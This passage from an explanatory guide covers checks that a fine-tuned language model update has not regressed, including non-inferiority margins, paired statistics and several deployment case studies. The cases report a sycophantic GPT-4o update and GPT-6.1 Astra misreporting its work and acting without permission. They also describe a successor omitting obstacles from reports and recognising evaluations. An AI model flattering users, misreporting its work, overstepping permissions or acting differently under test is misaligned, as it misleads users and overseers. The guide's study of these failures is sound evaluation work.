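$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

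Researchers disagree about how well the proxy metric predicts forgetting. According to Sheng and Lu, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that it does so strongly and consistently, while Howard Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Retaining by Doing* that its value is limited and inconsistent. Both papers studied total forgetting in controlled fine-tuning experiments.

The KL divergence measures how much behaviour has changed, not whether it has improved. Suppose the incumbent gives the right refund deadline 60% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time. If one candidate gives the right deadline 90% of the time and another gives it only 23% of the time, both have a divergence of 0.31. A low divergence on refund questions also doesn't rule out a large change on another subject.

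Sheng and Lu tested whether KL and other signals can predict flips on individual items. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a signal ranks a random negative flip above a random item that did not flip. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU-Pro, a symmetric measure related to KL detected change much better than harm. It scored between 0.94 and 1.00 among questions the old model got right, where any change of answer is a negative flip, but only 0.67 to 0.77 over all questions, where a change may also be an improvement.

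The best signal depended on the task. On multiple-choice questions and GSM8K, the new model's own confidence was usually enough. On a harder mathematics test, adding a measure of how much the two models' word-by-word predictions differed helped for three of the five main updates. The same kind of measure helped most often on programming, but one programming benchmark had only 10 to 17 flips per update. Combining several signals rarely did better than the best one alone.

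The old model's confidence did not reliably identify the items at risk either. Low confidence was a fairly good predictor of flips on MMLU-Pro, with scores of 0.74 to 0.84, but on the programming benchmark HumanEval the scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.64. If the shop retested only the items the old model had been unsure about, it could miss many losses.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they report showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. Sending a request back also gives up any improvement the new model would have made on it. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so a live system would probably do worse.

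Their results don't settle the dispute about KL, because a signal could predict how much a model forgets in total without identifying which items are affected. The results also cover only fairly small models, none of which used a separate reasoning mode. For now, the shop could treat a large divergence as a reason to test more, but a small one doesn't justify skipping the protected tests.

### Training a model to keep its correct answers

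Developers can also try to prevent negative flips during training. Echterhoff and colleagues studied the common case where a company replaces its base model and has to repeat its fine-tuning. Their method, MUSCLE, starts from the newly fine-tuned model and trains it further on the same task. Where the model predicts the wrong token, MUSCLE pulls it towards the old model's predictions. Elsewhere, it keeps the model close to the newly fine-tuned model it started from.

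This lowered the negative flip rate on HellaSwag from 10.3% to 6.1% for the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, a 41% reduction. Accuracy also rose from 72.9% to 79.5%, and a more accurate model has fewer flips anyway. After adjusting for accuracy with Yan and colleagues' method, the reduction is about 21%, so roughly half of the improvement came from keeping the old model's correct answers.

MUSCLE helped less when the two versions differed widely in accuracy. In the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, the old model solved only 3.4% of GSM8K problems. MUSCLE hardly changed the flip rate there and lowered the new model's accuracy from 30.0% to 27.0%. A weak old model has few correct answers to preserve and makes many mistakes that the new model can copy. Echterhoff and colleagues warn that the method might also pass on the old model's biases, but they did not test this.

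FlipGuard, the method of Zhu and colleagues, adds a supervised loss on the better answer during preference training. With PPO, it adds this loss when a reward model scores the original model's answer higher than the new model's. With DPO, it does so when the preferred answer has become less probable than it was before training, which directly opposes likelihood displacement.

On UltraFeedback, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, FlipGuard lowered the share of answers that got worse from 26.5% to 24.1% for PPO and from 39.9% to 31.9% for DPO. Win rates over the original model rose in both cases. FlipGuard also preserved some arithmetic ability. The original model scored 39.9 on GSM8K, while the DPO model scored 24.7 with FlipGuard and 5.5 without it.

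## Cases from deployed systems

Before OpenAI releases a new version of a ChatGPT model, it runs benchmarks, has experts talk to the model and tries it on a small group of users. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o went through all of these tests, but OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the release started. OpenAI then published two accounts of what went wrong, which make this the most useful case for comparing test results with what users experienced.

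### The GPT-4o update

The longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that reinforcement learning for these models combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. They were intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and one of them added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

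OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding back *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. An invented example shows how two changes that are harmless separately can do this. Suppose a frank reply scores 1 point more than a flattering one on the primary signal, and the flattering reply scores 0.6 more on user approval. If approval has weight $w$ in the total, training favours flattery when $0.6w>1$, or when $w$ is above about 1.67. If the weight starts at 1 and each change adds 0.5, the frank reply still scores higher after either change alone, but both together raise the weight to 2 and the flattering reply scores higher.

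The finished update generally did well in offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, and in an A/B test that gave the new model to a small share of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its deployment evaluations measured it, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI released the model because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

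The favourable A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked because thumbs clicks were part of the training reward and OpenAI also counts them in its A/B tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn approval will tend to earn it in the tests too. OpenAI's explanation is that the A/B tests lacked the signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. The new model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

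OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter account, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The shop could make the same mistake by relying too heavily on thumbs-up ratings. A customer may give the assistant a thumbs-up for saying that a thin jacket is perfect for Norway in January, then return the jacket two weeks later.

OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment. Neither account reports a training run without the thumbs reward, so the cause is plausible but unproven. The evidence that the tests failed is much stronger, since OpenAI describes what it measured and how it overruled its testers.

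OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measurement or a tester's impression, and even if the A/B test looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

Later OpenAI documents describe broader safety testing. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* adds emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the company's standard safety tests. *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* introduces test sets for both and uses language models as graders to compare the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 Instant. *GPT-5.1 system card* includes both subjects in the review before release.

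These tests only partly cover sycophancy. A reply that calls a poor business plan brilliant may not encourage unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, so it could pass the test for emotional reliance.

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, and entered a different version of it on LMArena, the site that runs the Chatbot Arena rankings. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta told The Verge that the entry was a chat-optimized version and that the company was experimenting with several. LMArena described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2025). Neither statement includes the data or rewards used to tune it.

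Meta's Llama 4 entry ranked second on the LMArena leaderboard, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. People who tried the released model found that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the entry's answers. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the entry's comparisons with other models, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the entry's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. LMArena later added the released version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

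LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted LMArena's policy as expected and should have made the customization clearer. In Meta's defence, heise online points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". But Meta did not mention that the results did not apply to the freely available model. LMArena now lists only models that are generally available.

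Human voters, like model judges, may favour long, formatted answers. But the drop in rank doesn't measure how much style contributed, because the two versions may also have differed in content. The score was attached to the wrong model, since the model that earned it never became the public release. This makes the case different from one where a bad model reaches users after good tests. The shop could make the same mistake by accident if it tested one checkpoint and then released it with new instructions or in a compressed form.

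### Goblins

The next case also concerns a habit of style, but this one reached users. ChatGPT tended to use metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to the training of an optional personality called Nerdy. One reward signal, meant to encourage that personality, also gave high scores to these metaphors.

After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. None of the usual measurements had revealed the problem, which OpenAI contrasts with bugs that show up as a falling evaluation score or a spike in a training metric.

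The numbers did not seem alarming at the time, but a few months later GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average for other responses.

To find the source, OpenAI took a model's answers to the same problem during reinforcement learning and compared the rewards for those with and without the creature words. The Nerdy reward was higher for answers with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. This is better evidence of a cause than anything OpenAI published about the sycophantic update, because the comparison holds the problem constant.

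OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, yet mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward makes the words more common in generated answers, some of those answers become data for supervised fine-tuning, and the model becomes more likely to use the words in any setting. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

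OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction in Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the words. Because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, nobody can tell from later models how much each step helped.

Mentioning a goblin does a customer no harm, but other habits could spread the same way. If the shop rewards a jokey tone for its birthday promotion, it should also check replies to ordinary complaints without the promotion's instructions.

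A test before release could easily miss such a habit. Suppose a word appears in one reply in 10,000 and then becomes 175% more common. A test set of 500 replies has about a 13% chance of containing it. The shop would do better to compare word counts in live conversations before and after a release, and to search any generated replies for unusual words before training on them.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, behaviour tests stopped a release before the public saw the model. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026) and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra that month, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

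The fullest report is Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which reprints a story from the Wall Street Journal. According to the report, the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing hard tasks without help, and less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, which includes giving up when a task becomes difficult. The report does not describe what changed in training and gives no losses, rewards or benchmark scores, so the case is not evidence that proxy metrics were misleading.

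Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest about what it had done. It also went ahead without asking for permission and at times used outside tools when this might be unsafe. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story, gives the same two reasons.

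Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. A model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle will finish more tasks, but it may get past obstacles that someone put there on purpose, such as the manager's approval required for a refund.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits its promise, since it had listed deception as a blocking concern in 2025. Without the test scores or the threshold, outsiders can't judge how far the model fell short. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the base model and train it further with reinforcement learning.

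The next release was GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's new frontier model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes from its system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. The new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI therefore accepted some loss in honest reporting, one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. The quoted extracts give no limit on the loss OpenAI would have accepted.

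GPT-6.2 Astra reportedly showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. A model that recognises a test may behave better there than in ordinary use, so Zvi argues that similar scores on such tests mean safety is getting worse. The evidence does not establish this, because a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, but the possibility is a good reason to check logs of real use as well.

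### Why the cases give no failure rate

The GPT-4o update shows that a large company can run offline evaluations, expert reviews and user trials and still release a model it soon regrets, but not how often this happens. OpenAI says it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the April update was one of the five and the only bad one, the failure rate was 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 72%. That range is too narrow, because OpenAI does not say how the other four turned out, and it gave the count only because one had failed.

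Companies seldom describe candidate models they rejected early or updates that went well. Mint calls the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety, but outsiders don't know how many weaker candidates companies drop without announcing it.

The explanations also come mostly from the developers, the only people who have the training data and can rerun the training. Developers benefit from describing a fault as understood and fixed, although OpenAI did make the unflattering admission that it overruled its testers.

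Cases like these are also skewed towards failures that people notice. Users complained about flattery and laughed at goblins, but a wrong refund deadline in a polite, ordinary reply is hard to tell from a correct one.

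## Deciding whether the candidate is better

Before its April 2025 update, OpenAI had good scores and a favourable user trial, but some testers were uneasy. It decided which of these mattered most only after seeing all the results. The shop can avoid this by writing its decision rule before training.

### What to fix before training

The shop saves the incumbent's current weights, instructions, tools and settings so that it can restore the model if needed. It names completing refunds as the target task and lists the protected tasks. For each protected task, it sets a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest drop in performance it would accept.

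The margin should depend on how much harm the mistakes would do. If customers ask 10,000 questions about their orders each month, a margin of 2 percentage points means accepting up to 200 more wrong answers a month. There is no standard margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses 2 points to compare the accuracy of two methods, and advises a smaller margin where a wrong action costs much more than a human review. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses 3 points.

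A developer who chooses the margin after the test can pick one that gives the result they prefer. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) set a margin of 5 points before testing whether models stay accurate when a user challenges their answers. One system passed, and the 95% interval for its change in accuracy was −1.5 to +6.1 points. It would have failed with a margin of 1 point.

The shop also has to grade every model it compares with the same program. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from a model's text. The model's reported accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, though its output was the same. This was one model on one test, but few fine-tunes change a score that much.

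Finally, the shop divides its test conversations into a development set, which it can use as often as it likes to choose between runs, and a *sealed test set*, which it uses once, to compare the chosen candidate with the incumbent. *PragReST* (2026) also separates the two, choosing checkpoints on a set that shares no items with its test benchmarks. However, it grades that set with the judge that supplied the training reward, so any bias in the judge also affects the choice of checkpoint. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, keeps its live items private and publishes its method, results and some sample items. The shop could likewise give its developers some sample conversations.

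### From twenty runs to one decision

Suppose the shop trains 20 versions of its assistant from the same base model and data, changing only the learning rate and the random seed. It can then proceed as follows.

1. Discard the runs that failed to learn, using the training logs.
2. Shortlist the runs with the lowest validation loss. This is safe only within one recipe, and only for gaps larger than a change of seed produces.
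3. Have each shortlisted run write a few hundred replies to development messages, and drop any run that loops, sends empty replies or gives everyone the same answer. This comes first because it needs no judge and little staff time.
4. Test the remaining runs on the development set for task success, output shape and protected tasks. Choose one and make no more changes to it.
5. Run the chosen candidate and the incumbent on the same sealed conversations.
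6. Release the candidate if the target task improves and every protected task stays within its margin. Otherwise keep the incumbent.

The last three steps follow a protocol from Zhang, Wu and Qian's *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026). In their version, a failure ends the attempt. If a developer adjusts the candidate and runs it again on the same sealed items, those items become a development set.

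With positive margins, a candidate could do slightly worse on every task and still pass them all, so the target task needs its own test for improvement.

### Why a weighted average is not enough

A single weighted score looks simpler. Suppose the shop gives refunds 80% of the weight and refusals to disclose addresses 20%. A candidate completes 6 points more refunds, but it refuses only 85% of requests for another customer's address, down from 100%. Its weighted score changes by

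$$0.8\times 6-0.2\times 15=+1.8$$

and the shop would release a model that gives away addresses. Raising the weight on refusals to 30% would reject this candidate, but one that gained 7 points on refunds would pass again. Any set of weights puts a price on a disclosed address, and a large enough gain elsewhere can pay it.

Spotify uses separate limits for the metrics in its product experiments, in which some users get a new version and others keep the old one. According to Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, at least one success metric must improve, and every *guardrail* metric must stay within its margin. For example, a change meant to increase music listening might have podcast listening as a guardrail. They oppose a combined score largely for practical reasons, since agreeing on one takes long research and experimenters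 find the results hard to understand.

Spotify's rule also includes tests of the experiment itself, such as checking that the two groups have the expected sizes. The shop's equivalent is to confirm that both models answered the same items and that neither lost many answers to server timeouts.

The shop can still reasonably trade off mistakes of the same kind. A wrong answer about a late parcel does roughly as much harm as one about a missing parcel, so the shop can treat both as one protected task and weight them by how often customers ask. It can also use a weighted score to choose among candidates that meet every limit, as Zhang, Wu and Qian do. A candidate doesn't have to be more accurate if the shop wants it for another reason. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends non-inferiority tests for models whose advantage is lower cost or a simpler design. If the advantage is lower cost,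 the shop would name cost as the target before training.

### Measuring the change

Both models answer the same items, so the shop should calculate the change item by item. Let $b$ be the number of losses (negative flips), $c$ the number of gains (positive flips) and $n$ the number of items. The estimated change and its standard error are

$$\hat\Delta=\frac{c-b}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b+c}{n}-\hat\Delta^2\right)}$$

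and the 95% interval is $\hat\Delta\pm1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$. Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, matter only through $n$.

| Items | Losses | Gains | Change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 50 | −1.0 | −3.1 to +1.1 |
| 5,000 | 300 | 250 | −1.0 | −1.9 to −0.1 |

With 1,000 items, the drop is not statistically significant because the interval includes zero. But the candidate has not been shown to stay within a 2-point margin, since the true loss could be as large as 3 points. With 5,000 items at the same rates, the loss is significant, but the candidate passes because the whole interval lies above −2. Whether the loss is significant therefore does not determine whether the candidate is acceptable.

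Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired calculation whenever two models take the same test. If the shop treated the two accuracies, 80% and 79%, as independent, its interval for 1,000 items would run from −4.5 to +2.5 percentage points, nearly twice as wide as the paired interval.

Singh turns the calculation round to find how many items a test needs. If the two models disagree on a share $p_d$ of items and the margin is $m$, then

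$$n\approx\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,p_d}{m^2}$$

The two constants correspond to a 5% chance of accepting a candidate whose loss equals the margin and an 80% chance of accepting one that has not changed. Singh applies the formula to two-sided equivalence tests, but it is too optimistic for them because an unchanged model would pass both sides only about 60% of the time. The formula fits the shop's case, where only losses matter.

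| Margin | Models disagree on 5% of items | On 11% | On 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,100 | 6,800 | 12,400 |
| 2 points | 770 | 1,700 | 3,100 |
| 3 points | 340 | 760 | 1,400 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed. The task's difficulty affects that number almost entirely through how often the two models' results differ. In Singh's data on compressed models, a 2-point margin typically requires 2,164 items on MMLU but 749 on GPQA, a much harder test, because compression changed fewer of the results there. All these figures hold only if the candidate is truly no worse. If it has lost 1 point and the models disagree on 11% of items, a 2-point margin requires about 6,800 items.

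The formulas assume that the items are independent. Ten versions of each of 100 requests would give the shop far less information than 1,000 separate requests. Miller found that on DROP, a test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points after allowing for questions that share a passage. The interval formula also becomes unreliable when few results differ. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, uses an exact calculation for its paired test when there are fewer than 25 disagreements.

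If the shop can't find more items, it can run each one several times and average the results. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that an unpaired comparison on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval needs a difference of about 11 points to be significant, but that pairing and averaging together typically reduce this to between 2 and 4.

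Repeated answers reduce only the error from randomness in the model's replies. The shop's choice of questions also adds error, which only more questions can reduce. Lowering the temperature to steady the scores is a poor substitute because, as Miller points out, it changes the behaviour under test and can shift the average.

### No significant loss is not proof of safety

Developers often treat the absence of a significant drop as evidence that nothing got worse. This rule is easiest to pass when the test is small or noisy. Zhang, Wu and Qian give an example in which the true loss is 20 points, the largest acceptable loss is 5 and the standard error is 10. A developer who releases unless the loss is significantly larger than 5 points would release this model 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for one who releases only if the confidence interval rules out a loss of 5 points or more.

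They also simulated a candidate that loses 2.2 points on one protected task, just beyond a margin of 2, and gains 8 points on every other task. Each task had 512 items. The table shows how often each of three rules released the candidate.

| Release the candidate if | 1 protected task | 8 tasks | 32 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every measured loss is within the margin | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| No loss is significantly beyond the margin | 93% | 99% | 99.7% |
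| Every task passes a non-inferiority test | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The candidate is only 0.2 points beyond the limit, so releasing it would do little harm. The simulation shows which rule keeps the error rate near its 5% target. Zhang, Wu and Qian did not test any language models, and their experiments are mainly synthetic.

Published claims about language models rarely meet this standard. In August 2026 Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, taken from research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation. None had a margin stated in advance, and none came with item-by-item results. Singh doesn't say any of the claims is false. Compression is a milder change than fine-tuning, but the same audit would be useful for fine-tuned models. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) is more careful. On one group of 40 comparisons, its 95% interval ran from −0.63 to +0.05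 on a five-point scale, against a margin of 0.25. The paper reports no detected regression but does not claim equivalence.

Tests for harm are still useful when a change should have no effect, such as moving the accepted model to new servers. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives a test that uses only the items on which two versions disagree. If neither version is better, losses and gains are equally likely, so an excess of losses is evidence of damage. The shop had 60 losses and 50 gains. Two equally good versions would produce at least that many losses in 110 disagreements about 20% of the time. For 300 losses and 250 gains, the figure would be about 2%.

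Kübler and colleagues stored part of a 70-billion-parameter model's working memory at lower precision and detected a drop of 0.3 points using more than 20,000 items. The drop was statistically significant, but most teams would accept it.

### Many protected tasks

Suppose the shop has 20 protected tasks and rejects a candidate if any of them shows a significant drop at the 5% level. If the candidate hasn't changed on any of them and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

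$$1-0.95^{20}=64\%$$

The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) compared several pairs of models on 546 cases. In one pair, only the first model was right on 17 cases and only the second on 6, which gives a p-value of 0.035. Holm's method, which adjusts for the number of comparisons, raised the p-value to 0.104, so the difference was no longer significant.

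For a release decision, however, requiring stronger evidence of harm lets more harmful candidates through, which is why the second row of the simulation gets worse as the number of tasks rises. The non-inferiority rule needs no such correction. The candidate must pass every test, so if it is unacceptable on one task, the shop can release it only by wrongly passing it on that task, which happens at most 5% of the time.

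Good candidates fail more often when they must pass every test. If an unchanged candidate has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has about a 1% chance of passing them all. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore plan each guardrail test to have a smaller chance of wrongly failing a good candidate. To give an unchanged candidate an 80% chance of passing overall, the shop can aim for a 99% chance on each task. With 11% disagreement and a 2-point margin, this takes about 4,300 items per task instead of 1,700.

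A team that can't collect enough test examples for each task should merge similar tasks or accept wider margins where mistakes do little harm. It shouldn't merge tasks that could fail separately. Kübler and colleagues found no significant drop in one compressed model's performance when they pooled six benchmarks (p = 0.21), but a test aimed at the largest drop on any one benchmark gave p = 0.014. They tried many models, so the second result may be chance, but pooling could also have hidden real damage to one skill.

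### The best of twenty looks better than it is

Choosing the run with the highest score favours runs that were lucky on the test items. If 20 candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, the winner's score is on average about 1.9 standard errors too high. On 500 items with an 80% success rate, that is 3.3 points. The shop's 20 runs answer the same items, so their errors are partly shared and the effect is smaller. If those runs are equally good and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the winner scores on average about 2.4 points above the average run.

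*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that this effect, the winner's curse, also occurs on private benchmarks, because it comes from sampling noise rather than leaked answers. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured it in programs that repeatedly rewrite a prompt and keep the highest-scoring version. Such programs normally use the same selection items in every round. Across nine settings, with 8 to 256 selection items, the measured gain exceeded the true gain by about as much as sampling noise implies.

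A developer who picks the best of several candidates has to test the winner on new items. Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the margin allowed. When a developer tested all of them at the 5% level and released any that passed, they released a harmful model in 97.5% of trials. Choosing one candidate on separate data and testing only that one keeps the error rate at 5%.

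To put several finalists through the sealed test, the shop can divide the 5% between them, for example by testing each of five candidates at 1%. In the simulation with 100 candidates, this reduced harmful releases to 3.0%. Alternatively, the shop can fix an order in advance, test each finalist at the full 5% and stop at the first failure. This suits a shop with a clear favourite, but if the first candidate fails, the others are never tested.

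The same problem arises over a series of releases. With a 2-point margin and a large enough test, five updates that each lose 1 point on order questions could all pass, and the assistant would end up 5 points worse on those questions. The shop can prevent this by comparing every candidate with a fixed older version as well as with the incumbent.

### Objections to testing behaviour

Testing behaviour takes more time and compute than reading a loss from a log, but the order of the steps means that most runs never reach these tests. Pairing also reduces the work. Across Singh's 1,707 comparisons, a paired test needs about a quarter as many items as an unpaired one.

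Kübler and colleagues suggest removing questions whose result rarely changes. They ran a model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro and dropped those it always got right or always got wrong. The remaining set was a little over half the size but still contained 86% to 89% of the questions whose result changed under two kinds of compression. The method is less suitable for fine-tuning, which can make a model fail questions that the incumbent always got right. The shop could use a reduced set during development and keep the full one for the sealed test. It would also have to adjust the margin for the reduced set, because a 2-point loss on the full set would be about 3.5 points on the smaller one if all the changed questions remained.

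Sometimes there is too little data to judge a candidate. Zhang, Wu and Qian tried their protocol on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, with a 3-point margin and only 35 to 37 test images per digit. It rejected the candidate in all five runs, and did so again in a second experiment where the candidates were slightly more accurate than the incumbent on average. Their formula is very cautious. With 36 images, its margin of error is about 41 points, so no realistic candidate could have passed. A shop in this position may never update its assistant, which is also harmful if the incumbent is poor. It would do better to use a less cautious formula and a wider margin, and to release the candidate to a few customers first.

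Another objection is that judges are biased, which matters where no program can check the result. A bias that affects both models equally mostly cancels in a paired comparison, but a preference for long replies doesn't cancel if only the candidate writes long ones. Random grading errors are a less obvious danger because they make the two models look more alike, which helps a bad candidate pass. A judge that is right 90% of the time about both good and bad replies shrinks every true difference by a fifth, so a real loss of 2.4 points looks like 1.9 and appears to meet a 2-point margin. The shop should have staff regrade a sample and tighten the margin if the judge makes many mistakes.

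Another fair objection is that any check becomes a proxy once developers select by it. They read the failures, add similar examples to the training data and try again, so the score rises faster than the model's skill. The sealed set delays this but doesn't prevent it, because each failed attempt reveals something about the items. The shop should replace part of the set with recent conversations after each attempt and keep count of the candidates it has tested.

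A fine-tune is sometimes meant to remove behaviour that an old test rewards. If the incumbent offers a voucher to everyone who complains and the shop trains the candidate to stop, a test that counts the voucher as correct would show a regression. The shop should change the expected answer before training. If it notices the conflict only afterwards, it can correct the test, but it should record the reason and run both models on new items, because otherwise it could explain away any failure as intended.

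### A decision for the support assistant

In the invented case below, the shop fine-tuned the candidate from the incumbent, so their losses are comparable. Intervals are 95%, and changes are in percentage points.

| Check | Rule fixed before training | Incumbent | Candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | For shortlisting only | 1.9 | 1.4 | Better, but does not count |
| Ranking accuracy on staff preferences | For shortlisting only | 55% | 71% | Better, but does not count |
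| Empty, looping or cut-off replies to 1,000 messages | No more than 5 | 3 | 4 | Pass |
| Refunds completed properly in 1,000 conversations | Whole interval above 0 | 70% | 75% | +5.0 (+2.0 to +8.0): pass |
| Win rate on 500 pairs edited to equal length | Whole interval above 45% | – | 51% | 47% to 55%: pass |
| 5,000 order questions | Loss under 2 points | 80% | 79% | −1.0 (−1.9 to −0.1): pass |
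| 1,000 requests with changed instructions | Loss under 2 points | 80% | 79% | −1.0 (−3.1 to +1.1): not shown |
| 600 requests for another customer's address | No disclosures | 0 | 7 | Fail |
| Decision | Every rule met | | | Keep the incumbent |

The seven disclosures are enough to reject the candidate, however many more refunds it completes. Even zero disclosures would not prove that a candidate is perfectly safe, because a model that discloses an address in one request in 200 has about a 5% chance of disclosing none in 600 requests.

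The result on changed instructions would also have blocked the release. The shop can't keep adding test items until the interval clears the margin, because stopping when the result looks good also selects for luck. It has to plan a larger test for the next candidate. Staff can read the seven failed conversations to find out what went wrong, and those conversations then move to the development set.
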